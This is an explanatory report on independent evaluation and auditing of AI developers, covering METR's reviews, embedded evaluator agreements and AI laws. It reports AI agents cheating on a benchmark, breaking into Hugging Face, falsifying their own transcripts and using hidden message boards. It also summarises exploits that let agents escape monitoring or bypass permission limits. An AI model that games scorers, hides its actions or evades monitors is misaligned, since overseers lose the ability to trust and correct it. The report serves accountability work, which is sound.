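In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument and its planned redactions.

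METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One concerned the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave things out, which makes the text less useful for catching bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It might not have found this without the follow-up question.

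METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one such interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in it. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into training or publish the company's answers to the checklist.

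The review changed the report. An earlier version of METR's text listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR agreed that the risk was low. It also judged that Anthropic's redactions were small, each marked in the text, and justified, so readers who can't see the redacted passages at least have an outsider's opinion of them.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the version it received in February and of one that Anthropic revised in March, and recommended the first. Publishing both lets readers see which criticisms the company dealt with only after an outsider raised them. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.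 The review therefore came too late to inform the original decision to release the model.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's public record supported it. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, published in October and November, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

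### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got the final model before release, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safety restrictions) and the full chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide, updated answers to a questionnaire and information about internal incidents.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same setup, and the result depended on how it counted those attempts:

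| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considered none of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader who saw only the first row would have missed both the cheating and the uncertainty.

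Approval rights matter even when nobody disputes the facts. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams were checking for confidential information, not approving its conclusions about risk, and it reports that it didn't change any conclusion, takeaway or tone because of their review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

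### A report that no company could veto

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report, METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full chain of thought, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR used the approved material to write the public report.

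The agreements didn't give the companies a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

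Any company could, however, have left the pilot without explanation at any time before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have known. A company with something to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave. The option to leave may also have persuaded companies to join, and METR says it offered this option partly because it needs good working relationships. Readers can learn something about the four companies that stayed, but they can't assume that others would have done as well.

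The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an outside investigation. OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR.

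The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

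The investigators originally had two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more, but the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day. METR told OpenAI in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from this, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days.

On the second visit, the evaluators tested whether the selected transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and found 15 that concerned the attack, but could trace only three of those to the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

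OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand, and invited them back for another two days. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to a specific action and 6 more to a likely agent. They also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first visit would have missed this, even though one of the seven questions was whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

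The team could then give a fairly detailed account of the attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands or results. These all appeared to be small experiments aimed at the scorer.

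Other questions stayed open, partly because the investigators had limited access. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Outsiders therefore couldn't test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

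Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents. The team used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. For instance, it failed to make clear that one agent's misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected any.

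OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's published account. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It drew partly on METR's work, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand or been asked to check it.

### The investigation METR had proposed

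A day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. The researchers would establish what happened and which safeguards were active, look for the cause in the model's training, and judge whether the company's remedies would work.

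METR proposes much more access than OpenAI gave. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face work fits the narrower kind, since investigators had transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model, and did not search for a cause in training.

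Similar access would have helped after the GPT-4o sycophancy update, when outsiders had only OpenAI's account of the cause. Under METR's proposed terms, investigators could have interviewed the expert testers and asked to see the training runs.

### Confidentiality and self-restraint

OpenAI argues that NDAs let it share things it would otherwise withhold, such as models without their usual safeguards, and that reviewing publications before release protects confidential information and catches factual errors. It points to assessments by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, all published after such a review.

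METR thinks it is very reasonable for a company to check that an outside report doesn't accidentally leak its intellectual property. But OpenAI's stated policy covers factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and companies and evaluators can disagree about what is accurate. METR understood that OpenAI wouldn't interfere with its conclusions, but that understanding was informal, and the contract would matter more in a serious dispute.

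METR also describes limits it places on itself. In the Frontier Risk Report, it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, which METR says it didn't do in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation or the 2025 review for Anthropic.

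Some of this is ordinary care, since a good evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, and METR stands by its conclusions in both cases. Its May review of Anthropic's report also shows that it will publish sharp criticism of a company it works with. But METR agreed that the risk was low in its reviews of Anthropic up to May 2026 and in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases don't show what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the evidence was confidential.

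Readers also can't judge what METR left out, and someone choosing between two assistants might want the comparison it avoided. METR has called for clearer rules about what companies must disclose, which would leave less to an evaluator's discretion. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to a progress report by METR (2025).

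Better contracts can't remove the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with companies as long as companies take part voluntarily. The Frontier Risk Report had the strongest publication terms of the four engagements, but METR still held back to protect its relationships. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 and would again need the companies' agreement.

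## Evaluators working inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have to ask the company for what they want to see. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR at first worked from transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which left out most of the relevant activity. An evaluator working inside the company can look for missing material without already knowing that it exists.

Suppose an embedded evaluator wants to know why an assistant began agreeing with more false beliefs in October. With a company laptop, the evaluator could search that month's change log and open the test results for each change. If one report mentions testers who thought the model's tone was off, the evaluator could message them the same afternoon. An outsider sending written questions would have to guess that the testers existed before asking about them.

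Embedded evaluators see more confidential information than visitors do, which gives the company more reason to control what they publish. They also depend on the cooperation of the people whose work they judge.

### Greenblatt's contract with Anthropic

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was trying to show that scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, could arise fairly naturally in Claude 3 Opus. He had already done almost all of the project at Redwood, but the new access let him redo some experiments in simpler and better ways.

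Greenblatt thought other companies should copy the arrangement. Outside researchers could use models in ways that customers can't, without the conflicts of interest that come with being an employee. He also thought companies would find it harder to control how the public understood research done by outsiders.

His contract was an ordinary consultant's agreement. It required him to keep secret nearly everything about the company that wasn't generally known, including information he created himself, unless Anthropic authorised disclosure in writing. Anthropic's communications staff reviewed his public description of the arrangement and let him publish the confidentiality clause.

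Greenblatt would have preferred no pay and asked for as little as possible. As a contractor, he received no shares. One critic objected that most of the conflict of interest remained, because anyone who hopes to get or keep access has a reason to criticise the company less. Greenblatt agreed that this affects all research that depends on a company's models, but thought that having no job or shares there reduced the problem substantially. They didn't settle how much of the conflict remained. That question matters more for embedded evaluators, because they have to judge the company, while Greenblatt was studying a model.

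### Two trials in 2026

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some of METR's own staff received a redacted version. More detailed findings came out in May with the Frontier Risk Report.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way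 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations. These terms were worse for the public than those of the Frontier Risk Report, although the researchers had worked from inside the company.

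### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He said Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR check whether it kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes him as saying evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems.

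Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

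Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood hadn't been free to disclose this in the summer trial.

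The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR (2026) describes its own six levels of confidentiality, which limit how many of its staff know any one secret. The companies' fear has some basis. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

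Trade secrets are harder to protect when they are also evidence about risk. For instance, a model's design partly determines whether people can read its reasoning. An evaluator may need to discuss that design to explain why monitoring works or fails, but the company may have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

METR made its own proposals on 14 October, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. For studying unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to a passage quoted by Mother Jones. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. The standard is more useful than "employee-like" access because few employees can see everything. An evaluator can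 ask what an employee would need to answer the same question, and tell readers what was missing.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

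Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

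OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter on 9 October. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, but didn't explain the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

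Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't fairly publish about former employees, or it may have used its information policy to remove critics. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post in thezvi's AI newsletter, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which is evidence of OpenAI's reputation but not of what happened.

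The uncertainty alone could affect embedded evaluators. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to talk to one knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety groups, but doesn't know what they did wrong. The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with such groups and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, and OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

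### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

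METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details" among these categories. Reuters' longer report describes all three as off limits to METR, which would be a tighter restriction, since evaluators can't assess the importance of information they never see.

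In the false-beliefs case, the six could probably find out whether Anthropic tests for the problem, what the tests showed and who approved the release. Without customer data, they couldn't read real conversations to count how often Claude agrees with people's mistakes, so they would need Anthropic to do the counting, perhaps with Clio.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest.

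| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies are working out terms.

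Anthropic requires newcomers to get its approval before publishing reports because they are still learning how its models work. New evaluators make mistakes, and a wrong finding could mislead the public. But a newcomer with an accurate and damaging finding would also need permission to publish it, and would know that the company decides who moves up a tier. Greenblatt's critic had raised the same problem two years earlier.

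### What six people can review

Anthropic compared the METR agreement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He predicted that METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and would miss things in areas they had no time to reach. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

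Six people can do a lot if they choose narrow questions. In the two 2026 trials, one or two researchers found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. The three Hugging Face investigators spent a total of 18 working days at OpenAI, whereas METR's six would have about 360 in three months. But the Hugging Face team couldn't read all its material, even though it was examining only one incident.

The six can also sample records instead of reading everything. By the rule of three, finding no sign of mishandling in 300 random incident reports would suggest a mishandling rate below about 1%. This works only if they can draw from the full set of reports, which an evaluator who receives selected documents can't do. Sampling will usually miss a single serious event, so an evaluator mostly depends on an employee to mention it.

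### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

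Each organisation has a different job. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the announcements:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A first phase on that run, with a second assessment still under discussion | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
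| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Continuing work | Selected findings as the work goes on |

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

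Apollo works under a stricter rule about what it learns in conversations. If an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the assessment, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

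This rule has some merit. Engineers can be wrong about work outside their own team, and outsiders can hold the company to a formal confirmation but not to a remark over lunch. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI might be able to guess who said it. After the October dismissals, employees have reason to worry about that.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI chose. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies did adopt the rule against working at two of them at once, it can apply only to individual staff.

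Transluce's work comes closest to addressing the false-beliefs question. A similar review before the GPT-4o update might have shown that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The follow-up planned for 2027 would also cover how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. The newsletter thezvi says this looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so the company has some independence. Its work may make the models safer without telling the public much about them.

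### The two arrangements side by side

Anthropic gave one organisation broad access, whereas OpenAI gave four organisations access to separate parts of its work.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Tasks agreed with each evaluator |
| Internal systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records, without the internal Slack |
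| Staff contacts | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Approval of findings | None needed | OpenAI isn't seeking approval of whole reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, with Apollo free to explain the effect |
| Outside specialists | SecureBio, on more restrictive terms | Apollo on subversion, Transluce on tests and Goodfire on models' internals |

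The difference in scope matters most for accountability. Amodei had promised that evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and the terms allow METR to assess the company's practices. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. But OpenAI brings in more kinds of expertise, and Transluce may examine OpenAI's alignment tests more closely than METR's six can examine Anthropic's, since they also have to cover everything else.

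### The dispute over employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed really able to talk to employees. She thinks this matters because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked. Unlike employees, evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

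Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves who serves on many of the evaluators' teams and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

All three dismissed researchers regarded the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise and thought the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the evaluators' own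 announcements also show how limited the access is.

Unlike critics who rejected the programme, Nathan Calvin, a commentator on AI policy, considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards better ones, despite finding METR's scope extremely narrow. A similar view appeared in the newsletter thezvi.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote on X that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

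OpenAI's reply explains why the terms vary between evaluators and may change. It answers the complaint about the promise less convincingly, because Altman chose that benchmark himself. Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier, without waiting for a standard. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test of whether access deepens, since OpenAI has already described what it should add.

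### First reports and the other companies

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. On 5 November it reviewed the section on automated research. METR lists both as external reviews, so they may have little to do with the new arrangement. The NPR story mentions concern in the field over a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. That report may be METR's November review.

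Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord. Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has given METR access and free use of models for evaluations. In those cases the evaluators worked with what the companies supplied, much as METR did with Anthropic and OpenAI before it had staff inside those two companies.

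## Audits, inquiries and legal duties

METR's evaluations all began with a company's consent, and any of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without telling the public. An auditor with legal backing, a parliamentary committee or a court can keep asking questions after the company wants to stop, and can impose consequences for a bad answer or prompt someone else to. Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, which voluntary access mostly lacks.

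### What makes a review an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a rigorous outside check of whether its safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditor must have secure access to information that isn't public.

An auditor compares the company with a stated standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the company's own policy, while an invited reviewer can look into whatever seems important. Without a standard, readers of an audit can't tell what would have counted as failing.

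An auditor also needs access that the company can't cut off when the questions become difficult. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to specify what auditors may examine. They also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses a request without a good reason, as established auditing practice allows. But a company that volunteers for one audit can usually decline the next, so only a law makes the access secure.

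Brundage and colleagues ask the auditor to report what it examined and left out, its conclusion and reasons, how confident it is, and what the company should fix. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Audits could have consequences if customers, insurers and government buyers favoured audited companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners.

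Their scope covers the false-beliefs case because it includes unintended behaviour, such as false medical information, and social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels AL1 to AL3, which instead describe what an evaluator may see.

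| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions, the chain of thought and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | All leading developers, as a minimum |
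| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine any decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or several parties working together | Nobody yet |
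| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Nobody yet |

As an example of "the most advanced" companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest those that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but think AAL-4 might eventually suit an agreement between the United States and China, since each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

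An AAL-1 auditor could measure how often an assistant endorses false beliefs, but would mostly have to accept the company's word about its own tests. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of those tests, read the release records and interview staff.

An auditor can be right about the part of a company it examined and still mislead readers about the whole. One cause is what the paper calls configuration drift. The company may have changed a system prompt, a filter or the routing between models after the audit, or the auditor may have tested a setup that customers never use. The gaps Wang and colleagues found between chat products and their APIs show how much this could matter. AAL-2 therefore includes a check that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

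### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving outsiders access that a company can't withdraw. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

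The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

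The Commission must give a reason for using these powers, for example that a company's documents didn't settle whether it was complying. Routine scrutiny relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched and found nobody qualified. Companies choose their own evaluators. The code describes appropriate access only in general terms, and Charnock and colleagues designed AL1 to AL3 partly to make that description more specific.

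The company sends its detailed report on a model to the AI Office and publishes a summary if that is necessary to manage the risks. The code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the false-beliefs case, but the code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which probably excludes an assistant that agrees with users to please them.

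### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. From 2028, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

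The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor has to sign the report.

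Under the Illinois law, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also sends redacted copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but the Illinois law doesn't expressly give auditors that right.

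The Act lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, from weapons-related capabilities to the security of model weights, and the auditor checks whether the developer wrote such a framework and followed it. Because the developer partly sets its own standard, a company with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with demanding commitments.

The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The audit would not require anyone to check whether the assistant endorses vaccine myths.

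### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, have the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Neither law requires annual outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Outsiders mostly see what companies write about themselves, though companies can be penalized for false statements.

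| Law | Who is covered | Who chooses the outside examiner | What the public sees | Penalty |
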